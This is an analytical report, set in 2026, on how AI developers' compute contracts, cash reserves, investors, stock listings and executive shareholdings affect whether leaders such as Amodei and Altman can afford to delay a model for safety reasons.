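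The gap is very sensitive to revenue, which has to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If revenue were 20% lower in each year and costs stayed the same, the gap would grow by $168 billion, to $446 billion. OpenAI's shortfall in November was already nearly that large.

Google and Meta pay for their data centers partly out of large existing businesses, mainly advertising, and they would keep most of that income if an AI model were late. Even so, both now spend more than they take in. Meta (2026) reported free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) of minus $2.1 billion for the third quarter. Free cash flow at Google's parent, Alphabet, was minus $9.1 billion, its second negative quarter in a row, and the company issued $28.7 billion of debt during the quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Microsoft's spending plan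 was $190 billion in April, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026), and $175 billion in November, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

### How a forecast that is a year off can ruin a company

In the February interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei argued for ordering less computing than a company hopes to need. In his rounded numbers, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A company that trusted this forecast would order $1 trillion of computing a year starting then, or $5 trillion over five years.

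If growth is fivefold instead, revenue at the end of 2027 is $250 billion, a quarter of the yearly bill. If tenfold growth arrives a year late, revenue is $100 billion, a tenth of the bill. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) highlights Amodei's description of the result in either case: "then you go bankrupt". Amodei therefore plans for hundreds of billions of dollars rather than trillions and accepts that Anthropic may run short of computing if demand is higher. He suspects that some of his competitors "have not written down the spreadsheet".

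He also said that revenue of $800 billion would not save a company with a $1 trillion bill. That is harder to believe, because a company whose sales had just grown eightfold could probably find lenders, or suppliers willing to wait, although one with revenue at a tenth of its bill probably couldn't.

Patel objected that anyone who believes Amodei's forecasts should buy far more computing. Amodei expects what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and those geniuses could work on AI research even if no customer wanted them. Patel said a company that buys $300 billion of computing a year would fall behind a rival that buys $1 trillion. Amodei conceded that buying more would bring some gain, but said that each further dollar spent on research buys less progress than the one before, and that the rival might go bankrupt first.

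So far Anthropic has underestimated demand. Its annualized revenue reached $65 billion at the end of July, according to Hindustan Times (2026), while tenfold growth over the year from $10 billion would have put it at about $38 billion by then. That helps explain why it bought expensive short-term capacity. It has also made Anthropic more willing to commit to large purchases in advance. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later.

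### Two growth paths and one contract

A smaller example shows how the error builds up when growth is less extreme. A company has revenue of $50 billion in 2026 and expects it to double every year. It signs a contract that will take 60% of its expected revenue, and its other costs are 20% of its actual revenue. On the slow path, revenue stays flat in 2027 and then doubles every year, leaving the company one year behind its plan. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

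| Year | Contract payment | Revenue as planned | Cash gained | Revenue one year late | Cash lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 60 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| 2028 | 120 | 200 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 2029 | 240 | 400 | 80 | 200 | 80 |

On the slow path, the company loses $140 billion in three years. If it began with $130 billion, it runs out of money late in 2029, even though its revenue has quadrupled since 2026. If payments then stopped rising, it would gain $80 billion in 2030, so a $10 billion loan could save it. Whether it could get that loan would depend on what lenders believed about its prospects as its money ran out.

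The faster a company expects to grow, the smaller the share of its forecast revenue it can safely commit. If it commits a share c of planned revenue and expects revenue to multiply by g each year, then after a one-year delay the payments take c × g of its actual revenue. For the company in the table, that is 0.6 × 2, or 120%. With tenfold growth, the same contract would take 600%. To cover its costs from revenue after a one-year delay, this company could commit at most 40% of planned revenue if it expected doubling and 8% if it expected tenfold growth.

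### What a delay would cost Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of what it could afford. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Computing cost about $10 billion that quarter and the operating loss was $567 million, so everything else cost about $7.5 billion. The $69.8 billion due within 12 months comes to about $17.5 billion a quarter, and the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, as The Tech Portal reported.

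Suppose a safety delay stops all growth, leaving revenue at $16.96 billion a quarter. Computing payments and other costs come to $25 billion, so the shortfall is about $8 billion. The table compares this case with worse ones.

| What happens | Total shortfall | Share of cash used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat revenue for one quarter | $8 billion | 6% |
| Flat revenue for two quarters | $16 billion | 12% |
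| No revenue at all for one quarter | $25 billion | 19% |
| Flat revenue for two years, once the biggest contracts run at full rate | $131 billion | 99% |

The last row uses Tom's Hardware's estimate that the five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year after delivery. The estimate leaves out Nscale, Lambda, AMD and the capacity due from 2028. Canceling the SpaceX deal would save about $37 billion a year and more than halve the yearly shortfall. No row includes the $107.3 billion that Anthropic raised in November from its listing and a private share sale. With that money, Anthropic could survive two years of flat revenue but not four.

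These calculations are rough, because payments won't fall evenly over the year and some of the other costs may not be paid in cash. Even so, the margin is wide enough that Anthropic could hold back a model for three or six months and still pay every bill, so its computing contracts are a weak reason to refuse a delay of that length.

Anthropic could afford a flat quarter, but it would lose about $8 billion in sales if revenue would otherwise have grown by another 47%, as it did in the third quarter. Some customers would switch and not come back. Weak revenue can also worsen Anthropic's financing terms. The company can pay part of its Broadcom leases with up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares. UA.News reported that the notes normally carry 9% interest, but the rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions, and Broadcom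 may then convert them at 85% of the market price.

However, a delayed release wouldn't leave the machines idle. Anthropic says that customers have consistently wanted more computing than it has, so chips meant for a new model could keep running the old ones. Chips used for training could also serve customers during a pause in training. Serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026, and each dollar of that spending came with about $6.80 of revenue. If enough customers were waiting, a pause could raise revenue, but only for a while, because a company that stops training "will fall behind", as Amodei put it. Patel guessed that the profits would last two months.

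OpenAI has less room to absorb a delay. It raised $122 billion in March, and CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) says it is on track to use up that money by 2028 even if all goes to plan. OpenAI too could withstand a delay of a few months, but it would have to explain the delay to new investors sooner.

### How the expected date of very capable AI changes the plan

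The leaders of these companies are planning for a major advance in AI capability as well as for growth. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In February, Amodei's hunch was that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses" would arrive in 2026 or 2027, give or take a year or two. He found it hard to imagine that AI revenue would not reach trillions of dollars before 2030. In his slow scenario, the "country of geniuses" arrives in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions two years later. Patel thought the goal was harder and further off, and he suggested that Anthropic was buying computing capacity more like a company that expected trillions of dollars in revenue in ten years. Meta has announced the aim of "personal superintelligence for everyone", but its third-quarter results give no date for it.

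A leader can expect very capable AI to come early and still be right not to risk the company on it. Suppose a large computing order gains G if it comes early and loses L if it comes late. The order pays on average only if the probability of early arrival is greater than L/(G + L). With a gain of $100 billion and a loss of $300 billion, that probability has to exceed 75%. A leader who puts it at 60% should order less, despite thinking early arrival more likely than not. This answers much of Patel's objection. Investors' patience therefore also affects the pace, because a company that can survive a bad year has a smaller L and can order more.

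An early date for very capable AI is a reason to slow down, because it leaves less time for research on keeping AI under control, but it also encourages companies to hurry by making a few months' lead look more valuable. The contracts make the pressure to hurry stronger than the reason to slow down, since a leader who has ordered computing for 2028 on the assumption that very capable AI will exist by then needs that assumption to be right. If OpenAI meets its target, it will have to decide how far to trust an automated researcher in roughly the same year that its March funding runs out.

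A leader who expects the most dangerous decisions around 2028 and wants to be free to stop should stagger the contracts' start dates, pay more for capacity that the company can cancel, and keep enough cash to cover a halt. The SpaceX deal shows that a supplier will sometimes agree to a 90-day exit, but most of Anthropic's other contracts have no similar term.

### Resale, renegotiation and safety work

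If only one company wants less computing capacity, it can find another buyer. SpaceX develops its own models, yet it agreed to rent chips to Anthropic for about $3.1 billion a month. Much of Anthropic's capacity would be harder to lease to others. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's TPUs carry a higher re-leasing risk than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them, according to UA.News. If the whole industry slowed down, every company would be trying to sell capacity at the same time. An agreement to pause could therefore make the contracts more of a burden for each company, even as it removed the fear of falling behind.

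Renegotiation looks more promising, because the suppliers would also suffer from a default. Broadcom has guaranteed part of the lenders' money for one $63 billion group of leases and could lose up to about $43 billion. Amazon and Google each hold Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, so neither would gain much by bankrupting it over a missed minimum. They might well accept later payments in return for a longer contract. But both also compete with Anthropic, and asking them for easier terms would give them some control over its plans. A late data center would also help, since several contracts charge only for what the supplier delivers.

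Anthropic needs nobody's permission to turn the capacity over to safety research. It runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it can move chips from serving customers or training new models to safety testing. Training, research and internal use cost at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026. If about 6% of that went to safety, the share Anthropic reported for one week in July, doubling the safety work would have cost about $360 million more, only about 2% of revenue.

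Amodei's toy model shows how a company ends up with spare computing capacity when demand falls short. The company pays $100 billion a year for computing. Half of it serves customers, who pay $150 billion, and the other half goes to training, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. If customers want only half as much, revenue drops to $75 billion and serving them takes $25 billion of computing. The company then has $75 billion of computing for research and loses $25 billion a year. It could give the extra $25 billion of capacity to safety work at no additional computing cost. But a company losing that much money badly needs a model that sells better, and it could use the extra capacity to train one.

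## Investors and the stock market: what they can demand and what they cannot

Investors can't order the chief executive of a frontier developer to release a model. They can refuse him money, attach conditions to it, withhold chips, sell their shares, go to court, or agree to sell the whole company. How much these powers matter depends mostly on how soon he needs more money. Of the two leading developers in late 2026, Anthropic had just raised $107.3 billion, while OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion.

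### The next funding round

A private company that loses money has to raise more from investors every year or two, and investors have the most influence just before they pay. In September, OpenAI sought to raise $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By 6 November it had received about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and was aiming for at most $20 billion in total, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. A week later, Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* cited a CNBC report that OpenAI had raised $15 billion. The round was still open in early December.

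These sums are small compared with OpenAI's losses. Interfax-Ukraine reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, excluding $2.6 billion of pay in shares, so the first $11 billion would cover about three months. OpenAI still has money from its March round, but it has no official credit rating, which makes affordable loans hard to get, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*.

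Investors in a round like this rarely discuss individual models. They invest on the basis of a forecast, and OpenAI's forecast is for revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. A leader who has sold shares on that forecast has a reason to release models on time, even if no investor mentions a release date.

### Board seats and conditions

Start-up investors usually ask for board seats and vetoes over certain steps, such as a sale of the company. Board seats give investors less power than usual at OpenAI and Anthropic, because OpenAI's nonprofit appoints all of the company's directors and Anthropic's trust elects most of Anthropic's. Investors can have more influence through the conditions they attach to their money than through board seats.

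Amazon agreed in March to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* reports that $35 billion of it depends on OpenAI's going public or reaching AGI. That is 29% of the $122 billion round (the headline's $157 billion is in Singapore dollars). The listing reportedly has to happen by the end of 2028, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. When OpenAI postponed its listing, it also postponed the $35 billion, which it can otherwise collect only by building AGI, a technology its leaders consider dangerous. The condition will matter more as the rest of the March money runs down. An investor could equally make a payment depend on an outside safety assessment.

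### Shareholders who are also suppliers or rivals

Four of the largest investors in AI developers also sell them computing power, and Google competes with them directly.

| Investor | Stake in OpenAI | Stake in Anthropic | Other role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $50 billion promised, $35 billion of it conditional | 14.7% | Sells cloud capacity to both and distributes OpenAI's models |
| Google | None listed among the large holders | 13.7% | Sells chips and cloud capacity to Anthropic; its Gemini models compete with both |
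| Microsoft | Roughly 27% in October 2025, before later funding | $1 billion of new shares | Sells cloud capacity to both; has rights to OpenAI's models through 2032 |
| Nvidia | About $30 billion | $10 billion of new shares | Makes the chips that most developers use |

The Anthropic percentages come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*, and most of the OpenAI figures come from SmartAsset. Amazon's and Google's Anthropic shares carry no votes, so the two companies get their influence from what they sell.

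An ordinary shareholder wants the company to spend money only where it earns a return, but a shareholder that is also a supplier can gain even when the money is wasted. Suppose Anthropic spends an extra dollar on Google's cloud and gets nothing for it. Anthropic's value falls by a dollar, so Google loses about 14 cents on its stake of about 14%. At a hypothetical profit margin of 30%, Google also earns 30 cents on the sale, which leaves it about 16 cents better off. A supplier gains from a customer's wasted spending on its products whenever its profit margin is larger than its stake in the customer.

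A safety delay affects these investors differently. If a delay costs Anthropic a dollar of value, Google again loses 14 cents, but it gains overall if the customers who leave Claude bring Gemini more than 14 cents of profit. Google also collects its minimum payments during the delay, so it may have less reason than almost any other investor to object when Anthropic holds back a model. Nvidia would also lose little if one developer paused and sold its spare capacity to another developer, but it would lose a great deal if all of them slowed down together, because they would order fewer chips and Nvidia's stakes in them would probably fall in value.

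Control of computing matters most when capacity is scarce and a developer has to ask for more. Investors can then offer money and capacity together. For instance, the United Arab Emirates' investment in OpenAI could come with an agreement on extra computing, according to a CNBC report summarized in The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO*. A supplier has less power between negotiations, because its existing contracts bind it as well.

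### The listings of 2026

SpaceX listed on 12 June, selling shares at $135 each and raising $75 billion. The total rose to $85.7 billion when the banks that handled the sale took up their option to buy more shares. The share price rose 19% on the first day (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and the company ended the day worth about $2.1 trillion. SpaceX's shareholders own a rocket and satellite business as well as xAI, so the share price is a poor guide to what they think of xAI.

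Anthropic followed on 19 November:

- **Price.** $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 that the company had first proposed. Demand came close to seven times the shares on offer, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*.
- **Sum raised.** $81.3 billion from 980 million shares. The co-founders sold about 24 million of these and kept the proceeds.
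- **Valuation.** About $1.5 trillion, counting shares that the company still has to issue to employees and others.
- **Private placement.** Another $26 billion from Google, Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC at the same price. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) points out that Google and AMD were partly fulfilling earlier promises.
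- **First day.** The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.

After a listing, a lock-up agreement normally makes insiders wait before they can sell their shares. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* calculated from the prospectus, before Anthropic enlarged the offering, that up to 316 million insider shares could go on sale on the first day and about 1.6 billion within 76 days. Up to 1.7 billion more could be sold after the annual results, and up to 3 billion more after the next quarter's results or the 180th day, whichever comes first. Many employees will therefore get their first chance to sell a large part of their holdings in the first half of 2027, when bad news about a model would be expensive for them.

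Anthropic has partly dealt with this. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, after two early chances to sell, most employees must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before a sale instead of the 30 that the regulator requires. They can't sell quickly after hearing that a model has failed its tests, so managers can tell them more. Listed companies often restrict sensitive information to a few people, which would be a bad way to run a safety program.

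OpenAI disclosed its own confidential IPO filing in June. It wrote that the listing might be some way off because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (Eadicicco and Duffy, *OpenAI files for IPO*). According to Asianet Newsable, Altman told employees in a message obtained by The Information that the faster recursive self-improvement looked likely to go, the more it could help to delay a listing, because rapid advances could bring unexpected changes. He also acknowledged that OpenAI's need for computing could push it to list sooner. In September he ruled out a 2026 listing, and TechCentral.ie now gives the first half of 2027 as the expected date. It attributes the delay to Anthropic's listing, but Altman had announced the delay two months before Anthropic's shares began to trade.

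Altman's reasoning could favor either caution or speed. A private company can stop a training run without its share price immediately falling. It can also speed up without publishing quarterly accounts or a list of risks, so outsiders would learn less about its research just when it was moving fastest. For OpenAI, staying private also means going back for money to the investors who have just cut its valuation.

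### What public shareholders can do

When public shareholders sell, the lower share price hurts a company most if it is about to issue new shares or pay staff in shares, and Anthropic does a lot of both. A lower price matters much less in the months after a large fundraising.

A short delay by itself also justifies only a small fall in the share price. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so nearly all of its value depends on later years. If a delay stopped growth for one quarter, Anthropic would lose roughly $8 billion in sales, or about 0.5% of its value even if every dollar were profit. A much larger fall would mean that investors had concluded something else from the delay, such as that Anthropic had lost its lead or would delay again. A chief executive can therefore limit the fall by explaining the delay well instead of leaving investors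 to guess.

Amodei seems to have worried about high expectations. He told Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, that the best advice he had received about listing was "Never let your company be worth a single dollar more than it's really worth." Less than a week later, Anthropic sold its shares above the top of its price range.

US law lets shareholders sue over misleading statements, but these lawsuits matter mainly when the share price has fallen and managers have hidden something. Shareholders would have a strong case if a company concealed failed safety tests to protect its share price, but little to sue over if it honestly announced a delay. Litigation is therefore one of the few investor powers that favors candor about safety. People other than shareholders sue too. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a rival, brought a case that could have led to major changes in OpenAI's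 leadership, but it failed in May because he had filed it too late. His lawyer plans to appeal.

A sale of the company is the most drastic possibility and the least likely. At most companies a buyer can make an offer directly to the shareholders without the managers' consent, so a chief executive who lets the share price fall risks a takeover. Founder control makes such a takeover practically impossible at Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, and a takeover of OpenAI would require its nonprofit to give up control. A developer that ran out of money might still have to sell itself. Few buyers could afford it, and the most likely are the large technology companies that already supply it and compete with it.

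### Does a listing make managers short-sighted?

The best-known evidence that it does comes from managers themselves. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more in depth. Of the executives surveyed, 78% said they would give up economic value to keep reported earnings smooth. Most would also avoid starting a project worth more than it cost if that meant missing analysts' forecast for the current quarter, according to a 2005 version of the paper. The executives generally preferred making such changes to the business over adjusting the accounts.

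Extra safety testing resembles the projects these executives would postpone, because the cost comes this quarter and the benefit, if any, is a disaster that doesn't happen. But the survey records what executives say about themselves, so it doesn't show how listed companies behave compared with private ones.

John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist (2015) made that comparison in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, matching listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The listed companies invested less and responded less to good opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. However, a study of US corporate tax returns by Naomi Feldman and colleagues (2021) found that listed companies invested more than comparable private ones, particularly in research. Mark Roe, a Harvard law professor,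 argues in *Missing the Target* (2022) that the damage to the wider economy is hard to find. Research spending has risen, and the stock market has put high values on technology companies with little current profit. Anthropic's IPO fits his argument well, since investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion despite its operating loss.

These studies apply only partly to frontier developers. The private firms in Asker and colleagues' comparison were mostly closely held, with owners who could be patient. OpenAI is also private, but it needs outside money again within months, so it probably faces more pressure from investors than Anthropic, which has $107.3 billion of new capital. Ample cash may help a leader who wants to delay a model more than private ownership does.

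Founder control removes part of the usual pressure on a chief executive, but not his own reasons to care about the share price. A founder with secure control can ignore a bad quarter, but the research can't predict whether he will, and some such founders are in more of a hurry than their shareholders.

Short-sighted shareholders could also hurry an AI developer's releases while slowing its development of more capable models. The executives surveyed by Graham and colleagues would sacrifice a long-term gain for this quarter's earnings. At an AI company, that could mean cutting safety research and releasing a finished model early, since a release brings in revenue at once. It could also mean ordering fewer chips and starting fewer large training runs, which cost money now and pay off later, if at all. Many of the investors who sold AI shares in autumn 2026 were worried about this spending. It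 therefore seems wrong to assume that Wall Street only speeds up the race, as advocates of a slower one sometimes do.

### How share prices reacted to delays and bad news

In the clearest case so far, investors welcomed a safety delay, contrary to what many people expected. On Monday, 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, and longer if it wasn't satisfied with safety progress by January. The shares rose 15.9% that day to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That added about $190 billion to the company's value.

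The jump in Anthropic's share price after the announcement does not show that investors reward caution. The shares had fallen as low as $73.85 on 25 November, as CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reported, but had recovered to about $92 before the announcement. finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) attributed the rise to a general rebound in AI stocks. Alphabet, which announced no delay, gained 7.4% the same day. In South Korea, 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, interpreted the jump as approval of the safety measures but also mentioned bargain hunting. The same article relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, a discovery that may also have impressed investors.

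The Nasdaq Composite index rose only 1.45% that day, so the general rebound doesn't obviously explain all of Anthropic's gain. But one day's trading isn't enough to separate the effect of the delay from that of the other news. At most, we can conclude that a six-week delay to the start of training, openly explained by a company with plenty of cash, didn't cause a sell-off. Delaying a finished model that customers are waiting for would be a harder test, because the company would lose revenue immediately.

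OpenAI has no daily share price to examine. It held back a model on safety grounds in September, just as its funding round was beginning, and investors later cut the valuation. Hindustan Times attributes the cut to the cost of AI infrastructure and possible new obstacles to data-center construction after the US midterm elections. TechCentral.ie also cites doubts about OpenAI's spending commitments and its annualized figures. Neither mentions the held-back model. That is weak evidence that the decision didn't matter much to investors, since they may not tell reporters all their reasons.

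Investors reacted much more clearly to weak sales. AI stocks fell on 8 October after a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). They fell again on 4 December, when investors learned that OpenAI's revenue had stalled after the poor debut of GPT-6.2. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's main backers, dropped by as much as 10%, and the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix by more than 6%, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. Microsoft, which is both a shareholder in OpenAI and a supplier to it, was down about 3% at midday. International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3%* noted that a weak jobs report and fears of higher interest rates were also weighing on the market.

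If investors care mainly about revenue, a leader can expect them to tolerate a delay until it shows up in sales. A short delay to training might never show up. A long one would, though perhaps only several quarters later, when investors would struggle to distinguish its effect from that of a model customers didn't like.

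## Pay and shareholdings: what leaders gain from speed, and whether pay could reward caution

Dario Amodei owns roughly 237 million Anthropic shares, so he became about $3.5 billion richer on paper when the share price jumped on 30 November, the day the company announced the training delay. Anthropic had paid him $17.96 million for the whole of 2025. A leader with that large a shareholding has reason to care about the share price even without a bonus.

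### What the leaders receive and own

Salary made up very little of the $17.96 million. Financial Express took the items from Anthropic's prospectus:

| Part of Dario Amodei's 2025 pay | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Salary | $654,167 |
| Restricted stock units | $9.26 million |
| Stock options | $4.03 million |
| Personal security | $2.75 million |
| Share buyback | $1.15 million |
| Private flights, retirement contribution and a valuation report | $0.11 million |

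A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share, which the holder receives when the unit "vests", or meets certain conditions. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. Amodei's stock units vest over time and also required the listing to go ahead, which gave him a small extra reason to want it. His options let him buy shares at $2.38 each. Anthropic valued the two awards at $13.3 million when it made them, but at the offer price of $83 they are worth about $222 million.

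His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, received $16.41 million, with the same salary and share awards as him. In 2026 each got a $1.38 million salary, another 2.9 million stock units and another 1.4 million options.

Even these awards are small compared with the shares the founders already held. According to Mint, Dario Amodei held about 240.6 million shares before the listing, and five of his six co-founders each held slightly more. If the seven founders sold equal numbers of shares in the listing, each sold about 3.4 million for $280 million, and Amodei kept about 237 million. At $83 a share, a 1% change in the price would change his wealth by about $197 million, or eleven times his 2025 pay.

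The chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, is in a similar position on a smaller scale. He received $720,250 in 2025 and no new share awards, but he held 13.9 million options, granted when he joined, to buy shares at $1.30 each. They are worth about $1.1 billion at the offer price. If Anthropic's board asked him to work out the cost of a 90-day delay, as Sharma recommends, he would stand to gain or lose about $11.6 million for every 1% change in the share price.

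Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, may own no shares in the company. He told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and the nonprofit's tax filing for that year shows pay of about $76,000. Celebrity Net Worth's *Why Does Everyone EXCEPT Sam Altman Own Equity In OpenAI?* still put his stake at zero in May 2026, although a leaked table of OpenAI's owners had "TBD" beside his name. Celebrity Net Worth is an entertainment site, which makes it a weak source for such an important fact. "TBD" suggests that he may be granted shares later, and a leader who expects a grant has a reason to please whoever will decide its size.

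Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in the Musk trial that his stake in the company was worth almost $30 billion, so a 1% change in OpenAI's value would change the value of his stake by about $300 million. He also holds part of Altman's family fund. The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties* reports that Altman gave him that interest in 2017, when it was worth $10 million. In an email read out in court, the head of Musk's family office predicted that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam as a result". Asked whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman said he didn't know that he would say it quite like that.

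Some of the conflicts of interest involve other companies. Brockman owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras while OpenAI was discussing buying it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses $38 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*. OpenAI later agreed to spend heavily on Cerebras chips. Altman has invested hundreds of millions of dollars in Helion, a fusion company, and left its board in March because Helion and OpenAI were looking to work together. A leader with no shares in an AI developer can still profit from its growth by owning part of a supplier.

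In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award for Elon Musk worth up to about $1 trillion, in twelve parts of roughly 1% of the company each. According to Tesla's proxy statement, the first part requires a market value of $2 trillion and the last $8.5 trillion. Each part also requires an operating milestone, such as delivering a million robots or reaching $400 billion of adjusted annual earnings. The award doesn't depend directly on xAI, where Musk's financial interest comes through his large holding in SpaceX.

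Mark Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 and owns about 13% of Meta. Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet and Google, is a hired manager. His reported pay for 2022 was $226 million, nearly all of it a share award meant to cover three years. Part of that award depended on how Alphabet's shares performed against those of other large companies. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, also a hired manager, received $96.5 million for the year to June 2025, mostly in shares.

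### What the founders' pledge changes

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give 80% of their shares to charity. They announced this in January 2026, when Forbes estimated each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, according to Fortune (2026). In the essay containing the promise, Amodei warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". By the time Anthropic went public, each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the whole pledge at $112 billion.

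The prospectus calls the founders' pledge voluntary and revocable, as Sataua (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, and the founders haven't fixed dates or recipients. Earlier promises by rich people have a mixed record. In 2024 Altman joined the Giving Pledge, whose members promise to give away at least half their wealth. The combined wealth of the Giving Pledge's original American members grew by 283% in 15 years, and much of their giving went to private foundations, according to an Institute for Policy Studies report summarized in Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025). In Amodei's favor, he promised 10% of his income to charity as a student in 2010, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026).

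If he keeps his pledge to give away 80%, about $39 million of the $197 million from a 1% rise is his and $158 million goes to charity. His part is still more than twice his 2025 pay. But the 20% of his holding that he would keep is already worth about $4 billion, enough to buy nearly anything money can buy. With or without the pledge, it's hard to believe that someone would take a serious risk with the world to have $5 billion instead.

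The charitable part may be the stronger motive. People benefit less from each extra million they spend on themselves, but a donor who thinks each extra million saves as many lives as the last has a reason to want the full $158 million. He could come to see a delay as taking money from the poor. Amodei has given no sign of reasoning like this, and a donor who cares about other people should also count those whom a bad release would hurt. Still, the pledge mostly changes who would benefit from a higher share price, without making a higher price less attractive.

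The pledge also doesn't reduce the founders' control. A founder can keep as little as 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing and still have a say in how the founders' joint 50.1% of the votes is cast, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. Founders also keep the status of having built the company that got there first, which may matter more to a scientist than money.

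Large donors also gain influence. Anthropic is putting about 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Including the founders' pledge and a program that matches employees' gifts, roughly a fifth of its shares are meant for public benefit. The fund is a company that Anthropic owns, so Anthropic decides who gets the money. "Nonprofits tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is," Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University says in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. Some of those nonprofits may work on AI safety. A group that hopes for a grant in Anthropic shares has a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic, and its budget shrinks if a safety scandal lowers the share price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) notes more generally that the value of Anthropic's giving depends on its share price.

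### Why owners pay in shares

Paying managers in shares is supposed to solve the principal-agent problem between the leader and the owners. Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy made the classic case for it in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (1990). They estimated that a chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in the value of a large American company, counting pay, shareholdings and the risk of dismissal. A manager who wasted $1,000 of the shareholders' money on a pet project therefore lost almost nothing himself, and Jensen and Murphy were not surprised that so many managers behaved like bureaucrats.

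By the same measure, most leaders in AI have much stronger incentives. The figures here count shareholdings only.

| Person | Gain per $1,000 added to the company's value |
| --- | --- |
| Average chief executive in Jensen and Murphy's study | $3.25 (including pay and dismissal risk) |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | About $13 |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | About $35 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | About $130 |
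| Sam Altman, OpenAI | $0, if he still has no shares |

The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* calls Amodei's stake, then about 2%, one of the smallest for a founder who takes a company public. That is still four times what Jensen and Murphy found at ordinary companies, and Anthropic is worth far more than any company was in 1990.

Tying pay to a company's value works well if the share price captures everything the owners want. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied what happens when it doesn't. Their standard example is teachers paid by their pupils' test scores. These teachers will spend more time on the tests and less on curiosity or clear thinking, which no test measures well. The more their pay depends on scores, the more the unmeasured work suffers, so the best contract may be a flat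 salary.

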